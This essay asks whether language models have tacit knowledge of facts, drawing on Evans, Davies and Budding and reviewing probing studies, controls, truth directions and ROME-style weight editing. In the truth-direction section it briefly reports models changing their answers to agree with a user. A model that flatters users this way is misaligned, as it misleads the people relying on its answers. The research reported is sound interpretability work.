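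Some prompts test a consequence of a fact rather than the fact itself. In Cursor's interview *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, Budding imagines changing a model so that it places Paris in Italy. If the model then also places the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower in Italy, Budding thinks one could argue that it has some form of knowledge. A researcher who had listed "The Louvre is in the country of" as an unrelated prompt would instead count the changed answer against the model. It would be better to score such consequences separately and to leave out those on which reasonable people would disagree, such as whether Parisians would speak Italian if Paris were in Italy.

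A similar question is how to count internal states. Wright noted that Evans's talk of 20 states requires an account of when two brain states are the same, which Evans left unclear. In a language model, one could count a vector of 4,096 numbers as one state or as 4,096. For predicting edits, it seems reasonable to count something as one state if it can't be divided into parts that serve different phrasings.

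### Can distributed networks pass?

Davies's doubts concerned networks with distributed representations, which represent each thing by a pattern across many units and reuse the same units in other patterns. In 1988 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described a "dimension shift" between symbols and such patterns. A symbol stays the same wherever it occurs, but a distributed pattern can vary with its context. In Budding's illustration, a network's pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from its pattern in "a cup of coffee". The network may therefore have no single pattern that occurs for every input about coffee.

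Davies argued from this that such networks lack tacit knowledge. If inputs about coffee share no physical property, nothing ensures that they engage the same mechanism. Without a common mechanism, a network lacks the causal systematicity that tacit knowledge requires.

Budding responds by weakening the condition of syntactic structure. The input patterns needn't share an identical part, as long as the model maps inputs with similar meanings to nearby regions of its vector space. This nearness is then supposed to make the inputs go through the same process.

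A single layer that multiplies its input vector by a table of weights W shows how this could work. Let every input vector have length 1, and let x₁ be the vector for "The Eiffel Tower is in". A researcher wants to shift the layer's output for x₁ by an amount d. The smallest change to the weights that does this is

ΔW = d x₁ᵀ

and it shifts the output for any other input x₂ by

ΔW x₂ = (x₁ · x₂) d

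Here x₁ · x₂ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For illustration, suppose "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to" has a similarity of 0.9 with x₁, and a prompt about the Colosseum has a similarity of 0.2. The Eiffel Tower prompt then gets 90% of the shift and the Colosseum prompt gets 20%. If changing an answer takes at least half the shift, the correction carries over to the new Eiffel Tower phrasing, and the model still places the Colosseum in Rome. So a distributed network can pass the test in principle, even if the two Eiffel Tower inputs share no identical pattern.

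But the calculation works only if phrasings of one fact are closer to each other than to prompts about other facts. If a roundabout phrasing had a similarity of 0.4 with x₁ and "The Arc de Triomphe is in" had 0.7, the correction would miss the phrasing and change the model's answer about the Arc de Triomphe. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, which can treat two neighbouring vectors differently when a threshold falls between them. Nearness therefore makes a common process more likely, but it doesn't determine what an input causes, as Davies's condition was meant to do.

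There may be a better answer to Davies. Two different vectors can lie on the same side of a boundary. If the next layer responds to which side they are on, then being on that side is a physical property they share, and it determines what they cause. On this reading, language models could satisfy the original condition. Two vectors would only need to share the property that the next layer responds to, and they could do so even if they were far apart overall.

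Budding's choice of the embedding layer as the place where similar inputs come together is also open to question. In a standard transformer, this layer assigns each token a fixed vector. "Coffee" starts with the same vector in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", apart from any information about position, so the dimension shift hasn't happened yet. Phrasings that all contain "Eiffel Tower" do have an identical property at this stage, but only because they share those words. "The tallest structure on the Champ de Mars is in" doesn't contain the name, so it lacks that property. The embedding layer also produces vectors for tokens, not whole prompts, so it can't by itself place prompts with similar meanings close together. For example, "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same token vectors in a different order.

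Vectors that depend on context appear in later layers, after attention heads have moved information between positions. Budding's condition is more plausible there, and some of the research Budding cites examines several stages of processing. The Champ de Mars prompt could end up near the ordinary Eiffel Tower prompts because earlier processing has identified the structure it describes. Two unrelated early processes might produce nearby vectors that one later process uses. The phrasings would then share only that later process, so editing it would correct both answers, while editing an early process would correct only one.

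Budding's main evidence that nearby inputs go through similar processes is that factual edits tend to carry over to paraphrases. Such results directly support a common factor in how the model processes paraphrases, but they don't show that nearness in vector space is the reason for it.

### Does the account group networks with lookup tables?

Schröder (1998), in *Knowledge of rules, causal systematicity, and the language of thought*, objects that Davies's criterion puts distributed networks in the same category as lookup tables. If Davies is right about distributed networks, neither kind of system has the required common factors, so both merely conform to their rules. This is hard to accept because a trained network can often handle inputs that were not in its training data, while a lookup table has no entry for inputs it wasn't built with.

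Generality and specificity scores can distinguish a distributed network from a lookup table even when both would fail a simple pass-or-fail test. In another example with invented numbers, a change aimed at the Eiffel Tower fact in a distributed network might switch eight of the ten phrasings but also disturb nine of the 20 other prompts. The network would score 80% for generality and only 55% for specificity, because its answers depend on too much common machinery. A lookup table would score 10% and 100%, because its answers share no machinery.

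Schröder proposes a modified version of causal systematicity and connects it with the idea that one physical basis can underlie several dispositions. For example, the free electrons in a copper wire explain why it conducts both electricity and heat, and removing them would remove both abilities. A network's weights might underlie its answers about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum in the same way, with no part specific to either landmark. Schröder concludes that an implicit rule might be psychologically real without having any effects of its own.

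That may be right about what a network knows, but it wouldn't help the developer. If the Eiffel Tower answers have no separate cause, the developer can't correct them without also changing the answers about the Colosseum.

Schröder also thinks that Davies's notion of a syntactic property is too weak to support Davies's argument that systematic thinkers must have a language of thought, an inner code whose symbols combine somewhat as words do. The boundary example supports Schröder. Lying on one side of a boundary is a physical property, but it is nothing like a word in an inner language. So a model could process every phrasing of a fact systematically without containing anything like a sentence about it.

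### Is the common factor about the Eiffel Tower?

Wright argued against Evans that we could describe the causal structure without mentioning meaning. As *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* puts it, the structure may show only that a speaker is sensitive to syntax (here, the form of the words). The same post reports a reply from the philosopher Alexander Miller, who argues that if a theory must deliver the right meanings to count as satisfactory, it is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms state.

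The strength of this reply depends on the prompts. If all ten phrasings contain "Eiffel Tower", a researcher could describe Z as a state that responds to those two words and promotes "Paris", and mentioning the tower itself would add nothing. The researcher needs prompts that test the effects of the words and the fact separately. The Champ de Mars prompt is about the tower but doesn't name it, while "The half-size Eiffel Tower on the Strip is in" names it but is about a replica in Las Vegas. If changing Z changes the answer to the Champ de Mars prompt but not the answer about the replica, a description in terms of words becomes a long list of expressions with little in common except what they refer to. Miller's reply is then convincing, because only the meaning explains why those expressions are on the list. If Z responds to the words instead, Wright's description is better.

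Even then, the experiment may not single out one meaning. David Balcarras, a philosopher at MIT, argues that if knowing a grammar just means being in a computational state with a certain functional role, then nobody knows a unique grammar. On that account, anyone who meets the conditions for knowing one grammar also meets them for many others that assign different meanings to the same expressions. A similar doubt applies to facts about landmarks. An intervention can show that ten answers depend on one state, and further interventions can rule out some descriptions of what the state is about, but they may not be able to rule out all but one. Budding accepts the milder view that whether we can describe a structure semantically depends partly on the concepts we bring to it.

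*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* goes further and denies that tacit knowledge is knowledge of any kind. Evans held that a speaker's tacit knowledge of an axiom shows up only in speaking and understanding, and the post concludes that such a state is unconnected to reasons or justification.

This is a strong objection to saying that a speaker knows an axiom about the word "John", but it may be weaker for facts in a language model. If changing Z also alters a planned trip in a sensible way, Z isn't cut off from the rest of what the model does. Testing ten paraphrases of one question can't show this, which is another reason to test consequences. In the *Cursor* interview, Budding acknowledges that tacit knowledge is a limited form of knowledge, a matter of whether a model can recognise that certain things are equivalent and treat them accordingly.

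### Other criteria for representation

Several philosophers have proposed criteria that classify the same networks differently. Budding's thesis combines one of these, Rosa Cao's representational pragmatism, with Davies's account. Cao counts an internal state as a representation if we can pick it out repeatedly and if manipulating it has the effects that such a representation should have. Those effects depend on the setting and on what we want to explain. Budding uses Cao's account to decide when a pattern of activity is a representation that explains something, and Davies's to specify the causal structure that tacit knowledge requires.

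The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about the memorising network. A researcher can find the state behind its answer to "The Eiffel Tower is in" every time that prompt comes up, and can change the answer by changing the state. For some purposes, the state might well meet Cao's criterion for representing where the tower is. The network wouldn't meet Davies's criterion for tacit knowledge of the fact, though, because the state plays no part in its answers to the other nine phrasings.

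In Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. The last requirement means, roughly, that giving the pattern the wrong value should make the system behave as though the input had a different property. Replacing "Paris" with "Berlin" tests this. But these requirements don't require one common part to serve every phrasing. If a layer contains ten separate Eiffel Tower states, the layer as a whole could carry the information, and the model could use it and be misled by it. The layer could then meet Harding's requirements without meeting Davies's.

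Davies allows common factors that nobody can interpret, while Harding starts from a property that the researcher can name and look for.

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein ask for more in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes four standards for judging when a model's internal states are like beliefs: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Coherence means, for example, that a model shouldn't treat a statement and its negation as both likely to be true, and uniformity means that it should represent truth in the same way across different subjects. Davies requires neither, so a model that stored each landmark's location in its own format, with no general way of marking statements as true, could be systematic about the Eiffel Tower and still fall short on uniformity. It could also be systematic while wrongly placing the tower in Rome for every phrasing.

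A model might instead have one internal direction that separates true statements from false ones on every subject, and use it in answering. That direction could do well by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, but it wouldn't be a common factor for the Eiffel Tower fact in particular. Reversing it would change the model's response to all ten phrasings of "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", but also to almost everything else.

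Wright's own proposal is the most permissive. Wright compares speakers with homing pigeons. We could try to explain a pigeon's ability by writing a program that would find the way home and then asking how the bird embodies that program. The states that embody it needn't correspond one to one with its instructions. A model could therefore embody the information that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris by storing it in three places, each enough to produce the answer to every phrasing. Changing any one of them might leave all ten answers the same, which would give a generality of zero, even though changing all three would switch every answer. Wright admits that we still need to clarify what it means for a system to embody information.

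## Is it enough that paraphrases produce similar activations, or that a probe can read their meaning?

Recording a model's activations is much easier than intervening on the model, which requires choosing a state to change and rerunning the model for every phrasing. Researchers can measure how similar the activations are for two paraphrases, which is a natural way to check Budding's condition that inputs with similar meanings lie close together. They can also train a probe to read something about the meaning from the activations. Neither test establishes a shared process, but good versions of both can rule out some alternatives.

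### Why text used alike gets similar vectors

The distributional hypothesis, which linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth developed in the 1950s, is a claim about texts rather than models. It holds that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. "Sofa" and "couch" both appear near "cushion" and "living room", so someone who knew no English could guess from enough text that they have similar meanings.

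Next-token training turns similarities between texts into similarities between vectors. Much the same words follow "She sat on the sofa and" and "She sat on the couch and", so training repeatedly adjusts the vectors for "sofa" and "couch" in similar ways, and they tend to end up close together. Something similar happens with whole sentences. A model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so when two prompts have the same likely continuations, similar vectors at that position will work for both.

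Words used in similar contexts can still differ in meaning. "Hot" and "cold" both fit "The soup is too ___", so they tend to get similar vectors despite being opposites. Similarity is also more informative in the middle layers than near the input or output. Just after the input, it mostly reflects shared words. Even the memorising network must end up with vectors that favour "Paris" for all its Eiffel Tower prompts, so we learn little more from similarity just before the output than from the answers themselves.

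### High similarity from shared words

The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a. Suppose we represent each prompt by a vector that counts its words, with one entry for each English word. The vector for "The Eiffel Tower is in" then has five entries of 1 and a length of √5.

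| Compared with "The Eiffel Tower is in" | Calculation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower stands in" | 4 ÷ (√5 × √5) | 0.80 |
| "The Leaning Tower is in" | 4 ÷ (√5 × √5) | 0.80 |
| "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to" | 3 ÷ (√5 × 3) | 0.45 |

The first pair are paraphrases, but they score high only because they share four words out of five. A prompt about a tower in Pisa scores just as high, and the travel prompt scores lowest even though it is about the Eiffel Tower.

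A model's activations contain more than word counts, but they often share a large component whatever the text. Suppose every activation vector were the sum of the same shared component of length 3 and an individual component of length 1, with all these components at right angles. Any two unrelated sentences would then have a cosine similarity of 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9. A high similarity between paraphrases therefore means little until we compare it with the similarity between unrelated sentences.

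### Paraphrases with a different structure

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, dealt with both problems in a study of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. They had ChatGPT paraphrase about 2,000 English sentences of six to ten words, giving each paraphrase a different structure, so that "We must carefully observe the rules" became "The rules must be followed with care". They discarded pairs whose word overlap was 0.65 or more. They also gave each original sentence a "syntax twin" with the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning, such as "We can barely see the stars".

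Their measure compares neighbourhoods. Suppose the original sentence nearest to the one about rules is about obeying a law. The measure checks whether the paraphrases of these two sentences are also close to each other. The score is 1 if the nearest neighbours always match and about 0 if the researchers pair sentences at random. A component shared by all the vectors doesn't affect the score, because shifting every vector equally doesn't change which ones are neighbours.

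Syntax twins scored above 0.7 in every layer when the researchers represented each sentence by the vectors of its last six tokens. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the middle ones, and their score clearly fell only at the last layer. A pair of paraphrases has the same words in common at every layer, so shared words alone can't explain the rise. The model's processing must have brought the paraphrases closer together.

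To find out what the paraphrases had in common, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the activations for each sentence's translations into six languages. They then removed the part of the English vectors along this average. This sharply reduced the similarity between paraphrases, mostly in the middle layers. Removing the average for an unrelated sentence had a smaller effect.

In a retrieval test, they also ranked all the paraphrases by cosine similarity to each original sentence. At the best layer, the right paraphrase was in the top three for 85% of sentences. This fell to 66% when they removed the sentence's own meaning average, but only to 83% when they removed another sentence's. Removing a similar average for sentence structure raised it to 90%. They also used a classifier to identify which of 96 grammatical patterns a sentence had. It was right 85% of the time with or without the meaning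 average, but only 10% of the time without the structure average.

This is good evidence that DeepSeek-V3 computes something that follows meaning across changes of structure, though it may be fairly coarse. The sentences covered varied topics, so the model could have matched many paraphrases by topic. It would be harder to tell "The rules must be followed with care" from "The rules must be rewritten with care". Acevedo and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't intervene while the model was generating text, so the experiment can't show that later layers use what the paraphrases have in common.

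### How researchers train and score a probe

A similarity score lumps together everything in two vectors, while a probe looks for one property. To build a truth probe, a researcher collects statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and records the activation h at the last token in one layer. Training then finds a list of weights, w, for the formula

p(true) = σ(w · h)

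where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This is the linear probe that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use, after subtracting the average activation from each h. They call w the truth direction. They train on 70% of the statements and test on the other 30%.

The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score from the probe than a random false one. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUC near 0 means the probe ranks the statements backwards, so its scores track something systematic, even if it isn't truth.

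### Why a successful probe may show very little

A model computes its activations from the input using fixed weights, so the activations can't hold more information about the input's meaning than the input does. The model can rearrange this information, for example by combining clues scattered across a sentence into one direction that a simple classifier can read. A powerful probe can extract meaning without this rearrangement. If the probe were itself a large language model, it could work out a sentence's meaning from the output of the embedding layer, before the model under study had done any real processing. This is why many researchers prefer linear probes.

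Knowledge of the world is a partial exception. The words "The city of Paris is in France" don't by themselves show that the statement is true. If a small probe correctly classifies such statements as true or false for cities that were not in the probe's training data, the geographical knowledge must have come from the language model's weights.

The other problem is that a model may never use the information a probe can read. A linear probe that gives equal weight to the memorising network's ten separate Eiffel Tower states can detect the Eiffel Tower perfectly, even though the network itself never combines them. Training the probe on nine phrasings and testing it on the tenth would reveal that the states are separate, because nothing in the training would have led the probe to give the tenth state any weight.

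### Controls

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed testing probes against random labels. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, a probe for parts of speech could simply learn that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb", without picking up any grammar. The control gives each word a random tag, keeps that tag wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Barez and colleagues define the probe's selectivity as

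selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 92% on the control has a selectivity of only three points, so it may just be good at memorising words. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), by contrast, probes for whether a count was odd or even scored at least 0.9997, and the control probes scored within 0.002 of chance.

Low selectivity doesn't prove that the information is missing. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity throughout training for two measures of sentence structure, because random tags for words were easier to learn than the true labels. The control also has to match the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that might have predicted success from a state's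 position in the text. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, so the control probes could use only position to predict success. All 50 real probes still beat their controls, with an average AUC advantage of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. With paraphrases, the shortcut to control for is shared words.

Another control uses an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which, under a standard analysis, a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs of people. The paper applies a simple probe to a BERT model with random weights and finds that the probe can tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance. This is possible because random weights scramble the vector for "awful" without erasing it. The paper recommends comparing every result with the same analysis of a randomised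 network. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

Testing on held-out wordings is the most relevant control for our question. The "honesty direction" in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* would have looked nearly perfect without it.

A newer method changes the labels to remove shortcuts. Correct answers may tend to be shorter than wrong ones, for example, so a probe for correctness could learn to detect length. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer trivia questions, added "True" or "False" after each answer, and trained probes to judge whether the added word was right. Both words followed correct and incorrect answers equally often, so neither the answer's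 length nor the added word could predict the label by itself. The probes reached AUCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on one set of questions not used in training and 0.57 to 0.68 on another. They beat conventional probes in five of six comparisons, but the conventional probes also read a different token, which may explain part of the difference.

Bhandari and colleagues mainly used a small neural network as their probe, and it usually did better than linear probes. They conclude that a single direction misses part of the model's information about correctness. But judging whether "False" is right requires combining the correctness of the answer with the word that follows it. If the model kept these separate, a neural network could combine them but a linear probe couldn't. So the probe may have computed part of the judgment itself instead of reading it from the model's activations.

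### Does unfamiliar wording make truth harder to read?

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether models still separate true from false statements when the wording becomes unusual. They used ten models from the Llama, OLMo, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The statements came from True-False, a dataset of simple factual claims, and from three question-and-answer datasets, MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. They altered the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, putting them in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French or Spanish.

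They measured truth in three ways. Two were probes on the activation at the last token, one linear and one a small neural network. For the third, P(True), they asked the model whether the statement was correct and compared the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers.

To measure how unfamiliar a statement was, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

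Perplexity is higher for text that a model predicts less well. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. For OLMo, whose training data are public, statements with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in those data (the correlation was −0.69).

On the original True-False statements, Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96 by all three methods. Across the four datasets, its neural-network probe scored between 0.75 and 0.98. Haller and colleagues then fitted a line to the AUC as perplexity rose. On True-False, the slopes for the two probes were −0.43 and −0.46, and the slope for P(True) was −0.64. Slopes for the neural-network probe varied widely between models:

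| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |

The slopes compare rates of decline, not the amount of AUC lost. A flat slope can also mean that the probe never worked well and so had little AUC to lose. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of sizes for this reason, as its AUC started at only 0.59. Even on MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly, the AUC started higher but fell at least as steeply (−0.67, against −0.53 for all questions).

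They conclude that models' knowledge is shallow and tied to wording that resembles the training data. They trained new probes on each altered set of statements, which makes the design stronger than it may first appear. A probe trained on ordinary sentences might fail on Yoda's simply because truth lies in a different direction there. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes probes that fail to transfer in this way while truth remains easy to read. In this study, even the new probes did worse, so truth had become harder to read from the probed activations.

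But they looked only at the last token, in a layer that they had chosen for the original wording. Unusual text might take more layers to process, or the information might be at another position. Acevedo and colleagues found similar patterns but weaker signals when they used only the last token. In one test in *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), probes could identify a property of a word only at that word's own position. The MMLU topics also suggest a problem of this kind, because the slope was −2.04 for world history and −0.57 for sociology, and the history questions were about ten times as long. Some alterations may also have damaged the meaning, since five typos in a short sentence can make a name unrecognisable.

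Negation is a special case because it reverses the truth value. It left the AUC of both kinds of probe unchanged, and Haller and colleagues conclude that the representations are robust to it. The result doesn't show this, because if every statement in the altered set contains "not", a model that ignored the word would still separate the same two groups of statements, and a new probe would only have to swap the labels. A set that mixed negated and ordinary statements would test whether the representations account for negation.

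Even perfect scores would not have shown that the model handles the wordings alike. The study used a separate probe for each kind of wording, so truth could lie in a different direction each time. It tests whether the information is present, but gives little evidence about whether the model represents it the same way across wordings.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that 13 models often changed their answers when a question was reworded, but often got at least one paraphrase right. They suggest that models have the knowledge but retrieve it inconsistently. Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses, though. A model that guessed independently on five paraphrases, with a 20% chance of being right each time, would get at least one right about two times in three.

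### Do truth directions generalise?

Testing an existing probe on new kinds of statement comes closer to testing whether the statements share a representation. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements about which country a city is in, then tested them on negated versions. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was close to 0, meaning the probes classified true statements as false and false ones as true. They had apparently learned to detect whether the city was in the country, regardless of negation. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked for both forms, but it still failed when the model had to count how many of five cities were in a country.

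They also put an instruction such as "Is the following correct?" before the statements. For simple facts, this made the truth directions almost perpendicular to those for the bare statements, while differently worded instructions produced directions very similar to each other. That similarity could reflect a shared process, or it could arise because all these prompts ended with "Answer:", so the probes read the same final token.

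Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found broader generalisation in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four, but did little better than guessing (AUC about 0.55) when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked on all of them. A probe's failure to transfer therefore doesn't show that there is no common direction, because the probe may have learned something specific to the kind of statement it was trained on.

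Their results also suggest that two truth directions can be perpendicular, and so look unrelated by ordinary cosine similarity, but still sort statements in much the same way. Ordinary cosine similarity between two probes accounted for 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data. A version that gives more weight to dimensions in which the activations vary a lot accounted for 98%.

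Ying and colleagues then added truth directions to Llama 3.1 8B's activations while it processed 1,024 factual questions. On average, directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5%, while the general direction, which a probe could read across the most kinds of statement, lowered them by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that the model may encode the general direction without using it to produce true answers, or that this direction mixes factual truth with the tendency to agree with users.

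## Do changes made with one phrasing carry over to others?

Editing a model's weights shows which answers depend on those weights, whereas a probe can find information that the model never uses. Suppose a researcher uses only the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" to compute an edit that makes the model complete it with "Rome". If the edited model also completes "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to" with "Rome", that answer depends on the altered weights too, which suggests that the two phrasings share a causal factor.

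Meng, Bau and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), both very old by current standards. They looked for the activations that matter most when a model recalls a fact, then edited the weights that produce them.

### Causal tracing

Their method for finding these activations, causal tracing, takes three runs of the model. The first is a normal run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the input embeddings of "Space Needle", so the model loses much of its information about the subject and will probably get the answer wrong. The third run has the same noise, but the researchers put one activation back to its value from the normal run. They repeat this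 for every position and layer, and measure how much of the answer returns:

effect = P("Seattle") with noise and one activation restored − P("Seattle") with noise

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the normal run and 8.5% with noise. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the subject's name, about a third of the way up the model, raised the probability by 8.7 points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed. Restoring the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while doing the same for attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the last position. There were exceptions, such as the headquarters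 of Mitsubishi Electric, where the important word was "Mitsubishi" rather than the last word of the name.

Tracing is done on one prompt at a time, so it can't show that two phrasings share anything inside the model. Meng and colleagues had to edit the model to test for that.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

The last step of an MLP layer multiplies a vector k by a matrix of weights W. Meng and colleagues treat this step as a key-value store, where the key k identifies the subject and the value Wk holds the information retrieved about it. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), changes W so that one key produces a new value.

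To place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME first computes a key, k\*. This is the average of the vectors that reach the matrix at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" when the name follows various short random texts. It then searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The search includes a penalty for changing how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower doesn't turn into something else. Finally, ROME updates the weights:

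Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it keeps interference with other stored facts to a minimum. Multiplying out the formula gives the change in the layer's output for any other key k:

change = s × (v\* − Wk\*), where s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) ÷ (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

For k\*, s is 1 and the layer returns exactly v\*. For other keys, s takes the place of cosine similarity in the earlier calculation, so the edit carries over to another phrasing only if that phrasing's key is similar enough to k\*.

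Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements, to test ROME. Each statement comes with two paraphrases and about ten prompts on neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is still right. For a statement about the Eiffel Tower, a neighbouring subject might be the Louvre. An edit succeeds on a paraphrase if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, and on a neighbouring subject if the old answer stays more probable.

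| Percentage of prompts passed | Edited sentence | Paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |

Fine-tuning the layer on the new statement changed the answers to most paraphrases, but it also changed the answers for most neighbouring subjects. ROME did well both at changing the answers to paraphrases and at preserving those for neighbouring subjects.

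Budding takes these scores as preliminary evidence that the edited MLP layer is a causal common factor, and therefore that some language models have tacit knowledge of facts. Budding notes that the scores fall short of 100%, perhaps because some edits missed the common factor, or because a network that reuses its units has no cleanly separated factors to edit. The relevant factor might also be spread over several layers. GPT-J is an early model, but Budding thinks it reasonable to expect the same of later ones.

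The specificity scores are better than they look, because the unedited models didn't reach 100% either. GPT-2 XL already preferred the false answer for about 22% of the neighbouring prompts, so ROME lowered its score by only 2.7 points, and GPT-J's by 4.1. High scores on the other measures are easier to achieve than they might seem, because a paraphrase counts as a success whenever the model gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris", even if its top answer is a third city.

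### The same name in every paraphrase

A more serious problem is that Meng and colleagues made the paraphrases by inserting the subject's name into sentence patterns from ParaRel. For example, "___ plays the sport of" becomes "LeBron James plays the sport of". Hase, Bansal and colleagues confirm in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that paraphrases in this dataset always keep the exact wording of the subject. ROME computes its key from that name, so every test paraphrase contains the words that trigger the edit.

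In GPT models, the change is then almost guaranteed to carry over at the point of the edit, because the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower stands in" are the same up to "Tower", so the activations there are the same too. Any change to that layer's output at "Tower" affects both prompts equally, even if the model processes everything afterwards in two unrelated ways. CounterFact's paraphrases have unrelated text in front, which alters the activations somewhat, but ROME accounts for this by averaging its key over random preceding texts.

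The neighbouring prompts don't rule out a crude association with the name, because they test the same fact about other subjects and no other facts about the Eiffel Tower. An edit that pushed the model towards "Rome" after every mention of the tower could score well on both measures. The penalty on "Eiffel Tower is a" makes such an extreme case unlikely, but it covers only one continuation. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses a broader test, which checks that the model's other facts about Prince stay the same after an edit changes who his sibling is.

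The scores are therefore good evidence for a common factor across a narrow range of phrasings, those that contain the subject's name. This is still informative, because a network could have treated each whole sentence as a separate item. But Wright's alternative description, in which the state responds to words, fits these results as well as one that mentions the tower.

*Everything is Editable* (2024) suggests that edits carry over to paraphrases in large part through the subject's name. It compares ordinary ROME edits, which are keyed to the last token of the subject, with edits keyed to the last token of the question. Switching to the question's last token lowered accuracy from 77.9 to 44.1% on the original questions and from 68.4 to 23.6% on paraphrases. Paraphrase accuracy therefore fell from 88 to 54% of original accuracy. For MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can insert many facts at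 once, this ratio fell from 86 to 72%. Part of the drop may simply be due to the question's last token being a worse place to edit.

One remedy is to test phrasings that refer to the subject differently. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tests whether, after an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model also names that sibling when asked about Prince Roger Nelson. *UniEdit* (2025) also tests aliases, both of the subject and of the answer. An alias can still share words with the original name, as "Prince Roger Nelson" does with "Prince", although the last tokens differ. A description such as "the singer of *Purple Rain*" would be a harder test because it shares no words with the name.

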